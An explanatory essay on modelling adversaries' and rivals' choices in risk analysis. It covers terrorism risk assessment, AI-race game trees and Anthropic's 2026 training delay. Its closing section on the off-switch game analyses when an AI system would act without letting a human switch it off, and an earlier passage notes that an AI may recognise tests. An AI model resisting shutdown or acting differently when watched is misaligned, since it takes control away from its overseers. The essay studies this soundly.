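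The committee had called worst-case planning conservative because attackers with other aims would do no more damage than those who try to maximise it. Worst-case planning does give an upper limit on the damage, but it can still direct money to the wrong place. If the attackers in the example want only to hit the station, because it is famous, heavy protection there leaves 20 units of damage, while moderate protection of both places leaves 50.

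At the department's request, the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt polled seven leading specialists. In a letter that DHS (2008) attached to its reply, they reported that five agreed event trees and related methods were useful for analysing terrorism. The other two had reservations about using these methods alone and wanted to add others. The seven may not have known the 2006 assessment, so the poll is weak evidence about whether DHS had used the method well.

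Ezell, Bennett (who had managed the assessment at DHS) and colleagues continued the defence in a 2010 journal article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on "our current state of knowledge", and that this is no different in principle for terrorists than for storms or machines. On this view, an analyst bases the probabilities on present defences and what intelligence services know about terrorists' aims and abilities, then revises them when the defences change. Ezell and colleagues measured risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the damage, much like SaferAI's formula for AI misuse.

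Someone can be uncertain about a thief's decision as well as about the weather, and can express both kinds of uncertainty as probabilities. But an expert may not be able to give a good estimate without working through the thief's decision, and people may forget to update the estimate.

A probability assigned to another agent's choice is also harder to interpret. One standard way to find someone's probability for an event is to see which bets on it they would accept. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, showed that this method does not work for an opponent's choices, because offering the bet changes the game. If a government holds a bet that pays out when terrorists attack a station, it has less reason to protect the station, and terrorists who know about the bet may change their plans. The published version of *Assessing Strategic Risk* instead defines the probabilities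 using only the strategies that are actually available. More than one set of probabilities may then fit, but the expected utilities are unique.

### What the attacker finds out

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that analysts should not condition attack probabilities on the defender's knowledge, because attackers act on their own knowledge. Gerald Brown had served on the National Research Council's committee.

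In their main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans and cares only about succeeding. Both sides know that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with 0.6. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

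On these facts the attacker should choose B, so the defender should apparently prepare for B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which succeeds three times in ten. Compared with no preparation, the expected number of lives saved is:

- Preparing for B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
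- Preparing for both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence therefore saves 36,000 more lives, even though B is still the likelier attack.

The simple answer is correct if the attacker can't learn enough to change its choice. Brown and Cox describe research that would move B's chance of success to either 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to either 0.35 or 0.25. B's lower figure is still above A's higher one, so the attacker always chooses B. In their last case, the attacker can find out whether each plan would work. It uses A if both would and gives up if neither would.

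| What the attacker learns before choosing | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Lives saved by preparing for B | Lives saved by preparing for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes its choice | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.40 | 0.60 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each would work | 0.30 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

The defender has the same information about A and B in every row, so the success probabilities alone can't determine which defence is best. Without any preparation, the expected deaths are 720,000 in the last row, where every attack succeeds, compared with 600,000 when the attacker learns nothing. Brown and Cox say that the risk is lowest in the last row because the attacker sometimes gives up, which is true of the number of attacks but not of expected deaths.

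An analyst who has thought of the attacker's research can handle the example with ordinary probability. If q is the probability that the attacker can find out whether B would work, and it otherwise learns nothing, preparing for B saves 540,000 lives whatever q is. Splitting saves 480,000 + 96,000 × q, which is more only if q is above 0.625. A defender who thinks such research is unlikely should still prepare for B alone.

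Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can model what the attacker might learn, but they object to asking experts for a probability of attack instead. They recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case when the defender doesn't know what the attacker could find out. In this example, that defence is splitting.

Records of past attacks can mislead a defender for a similar reason. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender knows only the totals in the bottom row of this table, while the attackers also know who carried out each attack.

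| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups. It looks harder only because elite attackers have nearly always used type A, so the defender would conclude that type A is the greater danger. If stronger defences against type A drove everyone to type B, and each group kept its success rate with type B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%.

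The defender has confused evidence with causes, like the company that copied its theft rates from the survey. The 46% and 11% are correct conditional probabilities, but they partly reflect who chose each type of attack. An AI developer that counts successful attempts to get around its safeguards could make the same mistake if the most skilled attackers have all favoured one method.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

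These problems arise even if the defender keeps its analysis secret. If attackers can read the analysis, they may change their choice in response to its forecast.

Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attackers read the ranking and avoid the top two attacks, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because those may be too unlikely to succeed. They carry out the middle one. The ranking is therefore self-defeating, and the experts can't fix it by moving the middle attack to the top, because another attack would then be in the middle.

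A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. Attackers who have little idea what would work may try whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack is then the one that happens, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. Forecasters could therefore build an excellent record without understanding the attackers.

AI developers publish information about their models' risks and safeguards, partly because laws such as California's SB 53 require it. Attackers could use a report that a model has strong safeguards against one kind of misuse and weak ones against another to choose which to try. Forecasts about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. If one country speeds up its AI projects because it expects another to race, the other may speed up in response.

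Even the chance that an attack succeeds can depend on the attacker's decisions. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker can wait for a good opportunity. If each day's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an attacker who strikes as soon as it reaches 0.5 succeeds 75% of the time and strikes on the second day on average. Against the same defences, an attacker who waits for 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time and strikes on the tenth day on average. An expert who estimates the chance of success in a model of AI misuse therefore has to assume something about how patient the attackers are.

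Ezell objected that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work for a full assessment. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of facts that only the terrorists know, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is sound, but the counterexamples don't show how often the simpler method fails in practice, or that a more elaborate method, which also relies on guesses about the attackers, would do better.

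Brown and Cox also cite 2005 research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts predict the decisions of other nations and political leaders slightly worse than random guessing would. That can't be true of everyone, since superforecasters have good records on world events. Their more worrying example is a US military research project that aimed to predict political crises with 80% accuracy. Its team found that it could come close with a crude model that relied heavily on past events continuing, but such a model misses every new conflict. A forecast based on past misuse of AI could likewise score well for years and then fail when attackers changed their methods.

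### Several methods on the same problem

In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) compared event trees, influence diagrams, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combinations of these by applying them to the same illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material.

Researchers have found that assigning probabilities to attackers' decisions is complex, especially because attackers adapt to what the defender does. Methods that model the attackers' reasoning break this task into smaller judgments and show explicitly how attackers adapt to each defence and how the risk shifts as a result. An expert who supplies probabilities for an event tree has to work out those shifts unaided.

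Gregory Parnell had chaired the committee that criticised DHS, so the comparison did not come from a neutral party. An illustrative problem also can't show which method best predicts what real attackers will do. But the result fits the station example, where the event tree estimated damage of 32 after heavy protection, while attackers free to switch targets would have done 60. According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, a summary of *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009), Parnell said that treating adversaries' decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and "may underestimate the risk".

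Von Winterfeldt, who had helped to defend the DHS method, later worked on a compromise. Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016) assume that defenders minimise their expected costs. They represent the attackers' choice by a conditional probability distribution, based on what the defender knows about the attackers' motives and abilities, rather than assuming that attackers maximise anything. This avoids assuming an all-knowing attacker, which DHS had objected to, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. Other methods derive them from a model of the attacker's own decision.

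### Which nodes in AI models are choices

To find the nodes where treating another agent's choice as a chance event matters, an analyst can ask whether anyone whose choices affect the outcome would act differently after learning or guessing the decision-maker's plan.

| Node | What settles it | Does it respond to the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| A memory chip fails during training | Physics and manufacturing | No |
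| The science of very powerful AI proves too hard | Facts about the technology | No |
| A rival overtakes during a delay | The rival's decisions and abilities | Yes |
| Criminals try to misuse a model | The criminals' aims and knowledge | Yes |
| Governments ban a line of research | Political decisions | Yes |
| Users stop checking an AI system's answers | The habits of many people | Gradually |

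Many nodes in existing models combine chance events with agents' choices. Carlsmith's first premise, that advanced AI agents become possible and affordable by 2070, depends partly on facts about the technology and partly on how much companies invest, which depends on what their competitors do. His fifth premise, that the damage grows until humanity permanently loses power, depends on how governments respond and on what the AI systems do. An analyst can split such a node, leaving the technical question as a chance node and modelling the agents' choices separately. An analyst may also need to model an AI system's behaviour in a test as a choice if the system can recognise the test.

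Some choices can safely stay as chance nodes. If a rival decided last month whether to speed up, without anticipating the developer's plan, its decision is a fact the developer doesn't know, and a probability of 0.2 expresses ordinary uncertainty about it. The combined behaviour of millions of users can also be stable enough to predict from past rates, at least until the developer makes a product change that alters their habits.

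An analyst may know that a node is another agent's choice and still be unable to model it well. *Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty* recommends game theory for a "known adversary", meaning one whose objectives and capabilities the decision-maker knows something about. A developer may know roughly what a commercial rival wants but have very little idea who will try to misuse its next model.

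A chance event can also become another agent's choice. A developer whose data centre loses power twice a year because of equipment faults can treat power cuts as chance events. If someone starts cutting the power deliberately to slow down a training run, the developer can no longer use the old failure rate to predict how often power cuts will happen, or when.

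## Models with several decision makers

The developer in the train-or-delay example gave its rival a 0.2 chance of overtaking during a delay. An analyst can replace that number with the rival's own decision by drawing a game tree, in which decision nodes belong to two or more agents and every outcome has a utility for each agent.

Suppose the rival sees the developer delay and then either races ahead or delays as well. If it races, it leads alone, which it values at 1 if there is no catastrophe. If it also delays, the two companies share the lead, which the rival values at v. It values coming second to a developer that trains now at 0.5, and a catastrophe at 0. As in the original example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the developer trains now, 20% if the rival races, and 4% if both wait.

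| What happens | Worth to the developer | Worth to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains now | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Developer delays, rival races | 0.784 | 0.80 |
| Both delay | 0.941 | 0.96v |

Game theorists solve such a tree by backward induction, which is the same as rolling back except that at each decision node the analyst picks the option that is best for the agent who chooses there. The rival races if 0.80 is more than 0.96v, or equivalently if v is below 0.833. A rival with a v of 0.7 would race, so the developer should train now, because delay would be worth only 0.784. A rival with a v of 0.9 would wait, so the developer should delay, which is worth 0.941.

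If the developer knows v, the rival's probability of racing is either 0 or 1. A developer who sets that probability at 0.2 is in effect 80% sure that the rival values a shared lead at more than five-sixths of a sole lead. People who know the rival could debate that claim much more usefully than the number 0.2.

The tree also shows whether a promise is credible. When v is 0.7, both companies would gain if the rival promised to wait and kept its word. The rival would get 0.672 instead of 0.45, and the developer would get 0.941 instead of 0.90. But once the developer has delayed, the rival can get 0.80 by racing, so the developer shouldn't rely on the promise unless something makes it binding.

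### What the game tree needs to know

The weak point is v, because standard game theory assumes that the agents know one another's utilities and probabilities, and that everyone knows that everyone knows them. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call this assumption unrealistic for counterterrorism, where opponents try to conceal them. The economist John Harsanyi relaxed the assumption by letting each agent have a private "type", such as a high or a low v. But the agents must still start from the same probabilities for the types and all know that they do. Two AI companies that hide their plans from each other are unlikely to meet that condition.

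A game can also have more than one solution. Suppose two developers, each with the utilities of the original example, must decide at the same time. Each gets 0.90 by training now. Each gets 0.941 by delaying if the other also delays, and 0.784 if the other doesn't. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which no agent could do better by changing only its own plan. "Both delay" and "both train now" are both equilibria. Both developers prefer the first, but neither should delay unless it is at least 74% sure that the other will. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium they will end up in.

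### Keeping a move in reserve

The developer might be able to respond if the rival races. Parnell and colleagues built a bioterrorism model with this extra stage. A defender invests in protection, an attacker chooses an attack, and the defender then acts to limit the harm. Chance nodes cover whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much damage it does.

In the AI example, suppose the developer can restart training as soon as it sees the rival racing. The late start leaves an 11% chance of catastrophe, and success is worth 0.995 to the developer because little time has passed. Restarting is then worth 0.89 × 0.995 = 0.886, well above the 0.784 from continuing to wait, so the rival should expect the developer to restart and can no longer expect a sole lead. If a close race is worth 0.70 to the rival, racing has an expected value of 0.89 × 0.70 = 0.623, and the rival will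 race only if v is below 0.649.

A rival with a v of 0.7 now waits, whereas in the shorter game tree it would have raced and the developer would have had to train at once. The developer's ability to restart reverses the recommendation, even though the developer never has to restart against this rival.

Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, give a version in which the attacker does as much damage as possible and the defender chooses the protection that minimises this maximum, allowing for the emergency response that follows. In their small numerical example, a defender with a budget of 3 buys protection that leaves damage of 6, 8 or 7, depending on which of three attacks comes. One emergency response would cut the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 each, and another would cut the damage from the second by 2. By splitting its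 effort evenly between the two responses, the defender limits the worst-case damage to 6.5.

That figure is deliberately pessimistic. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender responds without knowing exactly which attack has occurred. If it knew, it would use whichever response suited the attack, and the worst case would be 6. The model may also let the attacker combine attacks more freely than a real attacker could.

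Assuming that an opponent will do whatever hurts the developer most is more appropriate for terrorists than for companies. A rival company with a v of 0.95 would do better by waiting, which is worth 0.912 to it, than by racing, which is worth 0.80. An analyst who made the worst-case assumption would still expect it to race. A developer that relied on this analysis and had no option of restarting would train now and give up a shared delay that both companies wanted.

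### Putting probabilities on the rival's aims

Adversarial risk analysis assumes neither that the developer knows v nor that the rival wants to do harm. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) proposed it in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* for problems such as counterterrorism and competition between companies. The analyst advises one agent and treats the other's decision as a chance node, which the critics of the bioterrorism assessment said not to do, but derives the node's probabilities from the opponent's decision problem. To do this, the analyst draws that problem, states how uncertain the opponent's utilities and beliefs are, and calculates how often each option would be the opponent's best.

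Suppose the developer thinks v is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. The rival races if v is below 0.833, which has a probability of (0.833 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.67. The value of delay is then

0.67 × 0.784 + 0.33 × 0.941 = 0.836,

so the developer should train now.

The method can also show what would change that answer. Suppose a government credibly threatens companies that race with a penalty that would lower the rival's payoff from racing by 0.25. Racing is then worth 0.55 to the rival, so the rival races only if v is below 0.573, which has a probability of 0.15. Delay is now worth 0.918 and is the better choice. Any penalty above about 0.195 would be enough to make delay better.

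The rival's choice depends on its beliefs as well as its aims. If it put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 10% instead of 20%, it would value racing at 0.90, and the chance that it raced without a penalty would rise from 0.67 to 0.88. A developer with evidence that racing is dangerous may therefore have a selfish reason to share it.

Real applications have more unknowns, so analysts usually simulate them. In an example from Rios and Rios Insua, the US Department of Homeland Security is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It doesn't know what hijackers want or how likely they think they are to succeed, so a computer draws these quantities at random 10,000 times and finds the hijackers' best choice each time. The department thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces attackers who can analyse its decision and a 20% chance that it faces less sophisticated ones. The first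 kind attempts a hijacking in 84% of the draws and the second in 39%, so the overall probability of an attempt is 75%. The department's expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 100, is then 74 with marshals and 46 without them.

With these utilities, marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempt is above 31%, so the department would make the same choice even if it were certain to face the less sophisticated attackers. Although the simulation is elaborate, a rough estimate from it is enough to make the decision.

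An earlier method by Paté-Cornell and Guikema made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for the attacker. For a rival with a v of 0.7, that would give racing a probability of 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.672) = 0.54. Rios and Rios Insua object that an agent who maximises expected utility would pick the better option every time. In their approach, the uncertainty comes from the analyst's ignorance of the agent. However, this approach depends on the agent maximising expected utility, which a company with a divided board may not do.

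### Guesses about guesses

The hijackers in the marshals example can't see whether there are marshals, so they have to guess. To model their guess, the department has to model how the hijackers think it will decide, which depends on how they think it expects them to behave, and so on without end. Standard game theory stops this regress by assuming common knowledge. Rios and Rios Insua instead keep adding levels for as long as the analyst has real information about the next one. They then use a distribution that expresses ignorance for the last level, and test whether changing it would change the recommendation.

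The guess that stops the regress can reverse the recommendation. In the example of two developers who decide at the same moment, suppose one guesses that there is a 50% chance that its rival expects it to delay. That is below the 74% threshold, so it predicts that the rival will train, and it should train too. If it had guessed 80%, the same reasoning would have led it to delay. Adding more levels of reasoning doesn't help, because each level copies the answer from the one below. When the recommendation depends on the starting guess, the developer needs to find out more about the rival, perhaps by talking to it.

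The regress is shorter when the rival can see the delay before choosing, because the rival doesn't have to guess whether the developer will train. The regress returns if the developer might restart, since the rival must then predict that later choice.

Gil and Parra-Arnau (2019), in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, compared adversarial risk analysis with standard game theory on a police agency's choice between automatic software and human investigators for finding suspects online. Adversarial risk analysis generally led to more cautious recommendations about using the software, but it required more computation. The comparison shows that dropping the assumption of common knowledge can change the advice, though it can't show which advice would have caught more terrorists.

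### Choosing without a single probability

A developer may have no good reason to think that every v from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely. It could instead state a range for r, the probability that the rival races, and look for an option that does tolerably well throughout the range. Two common rules for this are maximin and minimax regret. Under maximin, the developer picks the option whose worst result is best. Under minimax regret, it picks the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best choice for the true r, is smallest.

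| Range for r | Worst value of delay | Largest regret from training now | Largest regret from delay | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.784 | 0.041 | 0.116 | Train now | Train now |
| 0.15 to 0.67 | 0.836 | 0.017 | 0.064 | Train now | Train now |
| 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.886 | 0.033 | 0.014 | Train now | Delay |

Training now is worth 0.90 whatever r is, so a developer using maximin would reject delay if any value in the range is above the break-even point of 0.26. Even a developer who was nearly sure that r was 0.05 but couldn't rule out 0.3 would have to train at once. Minimax regret is less extreme. In this example, a developer using it would reject delay only if the midpoint of the range is above 0.26, so the decision depends heavily on the choice of end points.

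Maximin, a cautious rule, recommends training a dangerous system immediately here because it is applied only to uncertainty about the rival. If the developer is also unsure whether training now carries a 5% or a 30% chance of catastrophe, the worst value of training now falls to 0.70. Maximin then favours delay, which is worth at least 0.784 if the other risks stay as they were. Someone who asks for a "worst-case" decision about AI should therefore say which uncertainties it should cover.

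### Influence diagrams with several agents

Game trees grow as quickly as trees for single-agent problems. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) points out that an ordinary influence diagram has only one decision maker, so an adversary can appear only as a chance event. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) extended influence diagrams to several agents by assigning each decision node and each utility node to one agent.

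The train-or-delay game needs five nodes: a decision for each company, one chance node for catastrophe, and a utility for each company. An arrow into a decision node represents what the agent knows when it chooses. The arrow from the developer's decision to the rival's means the rival sees the delay. Deleting that arrow gives the version in which neither company knows what the other has done.

An analyst can use the arrows to work out whose choice depends on whose. Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if an agent needs to consider how the first will be made to choose well at the second. When an arrow shows that the rival can see the delay, the rival's plan is relevant to the developer, but the developer's plan isn't relevant to the rival, because the rival can see what the developer did. The analyst can therefore solve the rival's decision first and then the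 developer's. Without that arrow, each plan is relevant to the other, and the analyst has to solve them together. In a large game, the analyst can use this test to split the problem into smaller games and solve them one after another.

Relevance can change when one company has private information. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer's tests have found a serious danger. It would delay 90% of the time if they had and 20% of the time if they hadn't. A rival that sees a delay should raise the probability of a serious danger to

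0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66.

The rival now has to think about the developer's policy as well as its action, because the policy determines what a delay reveals. News of a delay might frighten the rival into waiting, or it might suggest that the developer is stuck and the rival can take the lead. Rios and Rios Insua analyse a similar problem, in which a defender's choice of sites to protect could reveal which ones are vulnerable.

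Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, added causal arrows to these diagrams, so that an analyst can ask what would happen if someone changed the rules and the agents adapted. Their case study is the British home insurance market, where insurers offered new customers low prices and charged them more on renewal. The regulator proposed to ban this practice. In a simplified model with two insurers, both charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. Under the ban, one charges everyone £250 and the other £288, because customers who never switch are worth more to the insurers than customers they might win over. The average customer is about £29 worse off. If the regulator also removes the £38 cost of switching, both insurers charge £224, and customers are £20 better off than before the ban.

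An analyst who assumed the insurers would behave as before would have missed the price rises. The case study also distinguishes between a rule that agents know about before they set their policies and a change that comes after they have committed to them. For an AI developer, this corresponds to the difference between announcing a delay and keeping it secret. Rivals can't respond to a secret delay, which also means they can't copy it.

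Like single-agent influence diagrams, multi-agent ones can be exponentially smaller than the matching tree, but they are less clear when some paths end early. Hammond and colleagues show that they can also contain more subgames than the tree. Subgames are parts that an analyst can solve separately, and they help to rule out threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out. But a diagram doesn't solve the problems of unknown utilities and multiple equilibria, and the analyst still has to supply v.

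### A race in which safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model of competition between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the outcome is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

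In one version, every team knows the capabilities of all the others. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It will leave the leader alone only if s is at most Δ / e, so the leader chooses

s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e.

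If the lead is 0.3 and the teams regard defeat as no better than a disaster (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If they mind defeat only half as much, the leader chooses 0.6. Adding teams raises the risk because it tends to shrink the lead. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

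Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. This counts against the hope that openness about capabilities will make a race safer. The result doesn't cover openness about whether rivals are keeping an agreement, because the model contains no agreements. Each team responds perfectly to the others, but all of them choose once and at the same time, so none can watch what the others do before deciding whether to continue.

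### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model.) The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

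According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. As an experiment, Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days.

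The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) gives the group's medians in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | What it postpones | By how long | Source |
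|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
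| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate and calls the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait very uncertain. Those figures also rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

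The six-week delay gains so little time because it holds up one stage of one model while other research continues. Gould and Bostock give a similar explanation for the waiting periods: a company that can't use its newest model for research can use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. These estimates measure time and don't give the probability that a competitor will speed up, slow down or carry on as before. An analyst would have to add the competitor's decision to use them in a game tree.

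Amodei's figure of six weeks lost and Lifland's of 2 to 3 days would lead to very different trees. If the nearest rival is three months behind, losing six weeks uses up half of the lead, and losing 2 to 3 days about 3%. If Lifland is right, a rival would gain little from a sprint, but Anthropic would also gain little time, so the main benefit would have to come from what the company does in those weeks. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

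### How rivals might respond

The example assumed that the rival can see the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* disputes this in Anthropic's case, because nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Since a false statement there would carry legal risks, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something. In an influence diagram, the arrow from Anthropic's decision to a rival's would therefore carry only limited information, and a rival that doubts the delay has less reason to match it.

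Some responses from rivals might be helpful. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in that practice. The blogger thezvi agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this can happen, but argues that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence also induces others to race. A game tree needs separate branches for these two effects, since a rival could copy Anthropic's security measures and still refuse to slow down. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, which is neither racing nor delaying.

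80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that no AI company wants to slow down first, because its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers each week that it holds back. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A competitor that reads this rule before deciding whether to drop its safeguards can see that any advantage from doing so may not last. But if it drops them anyway, two companies may be running the risk instead of one.

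#### Pauses that end if nobody follows

Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that critics of unilateral pauses have attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops work on capabilities, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. This is close to the option to restart in the train-or-delay example. With v again equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, that option cuts the rival's chance of racing to 0.30 and makes delay worth 0.924, compared with 0.90 for training now. Even if the rival were certain to race, the developer would lose only 0.014 by trying a delay.

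Irving also disputes the claim that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. Such a promise requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions, which they seldom do. This objection also applies to some extent to Irving's own proposal, because a company that has paused must judge whether the others have followed.

If there is a 50% chance that the developer fails to notice the rival racing and keeps waiting, the rival's expected gain from racing rises to 0.712 and its chance of racing rises to 0.48. Delay is then worth 0.890, so the developer should train now. The case for a conditional pause therefore depends heavily on how well companies can observe one another.

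Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. The US would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing. This policy treats China's response as a real choice and makes the next American decision depend on it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead, so no American company or government could do it alone.

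#### Making it costly to race

Several proposals would change the rival's incentives directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is central to the agreement because the parties don't trust each other. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would pause frontier development for a couple of years and include measures to stop countries cheating. Semafor compares the plan's picture of world leaders cooperating to a fairy tale.

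In the train-or-delay example, a company that might break an agreement considers the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and that product has to exceed about 0.195 before the developer should delay. Inspectors would therefore need to catch at least 78% of violations with a penalty of 0.25, or 39% with a penalty of 0.5. But a penalty of 0.5 would take away more than half of what the rival expects to gain by racing, and a government that hopes to benefit from its own company's lead may be unwilling to impose it.

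## When the AI system's choice or one's own later choice is a branch

Inspectors and penalties can discourage a company from racing, but it is harder to say whether anything could discourage an AI system from harming people. Existing models represent this uncertainty as a probability. ASI-PATH, for instance, has a node for whether anything deters a superintelligence from acting unsafely. Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's argument that nothing could deter a system that already had a decisive strategic advantage. If Bostrom is right, deterrence can work only earlier, while people can still switch the system off. Whether they succeed depends partly on whether the system chooses to let them.

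### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this choice with one machine and one human. The machine is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. Its only goal is to do what is best for the human, and it has three options:

- act at once, without giving the human a say, which is worth U;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it (worth U) or switches the machine off (worth 0);
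- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the machine assigns an 80% chance to the action being worth 10 and a 20% chance to it being worth −20 (these numbers are invented). The value of waiting depends on how the machine models the human.

| Machine's option | Human switches it off exactly when the action is bad | Human switches it off 20% of the time at random |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | 4 |
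| Propose and wait | 8 | 3.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human uses the switch 20% of the time in both columns. In the first, the machine should wait, because the human's decision carries information about U. In the second, waiting only adds a chance of losing a good action, so the machine should act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that replacing the human's decision node with a chance node removes the machine's reason to defer. A machine can therefore make the same mistake about people that analysts make when they treat the decisions of terrorists and rival companies as chance events.

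People also make mistakes. Let G be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good (0.8 × 10 = 8) and L the expected loss from the cases where it is bad (0.2 × 20 = 4). If the human makes the wrong call with probability ε in either case, waiting is worth (1 − ε) × G − ε × L, while acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting is better if

ε < L / (G + L),

which is one-third in this example. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery is at the other extreme. The car knows very well what it should do and the child doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

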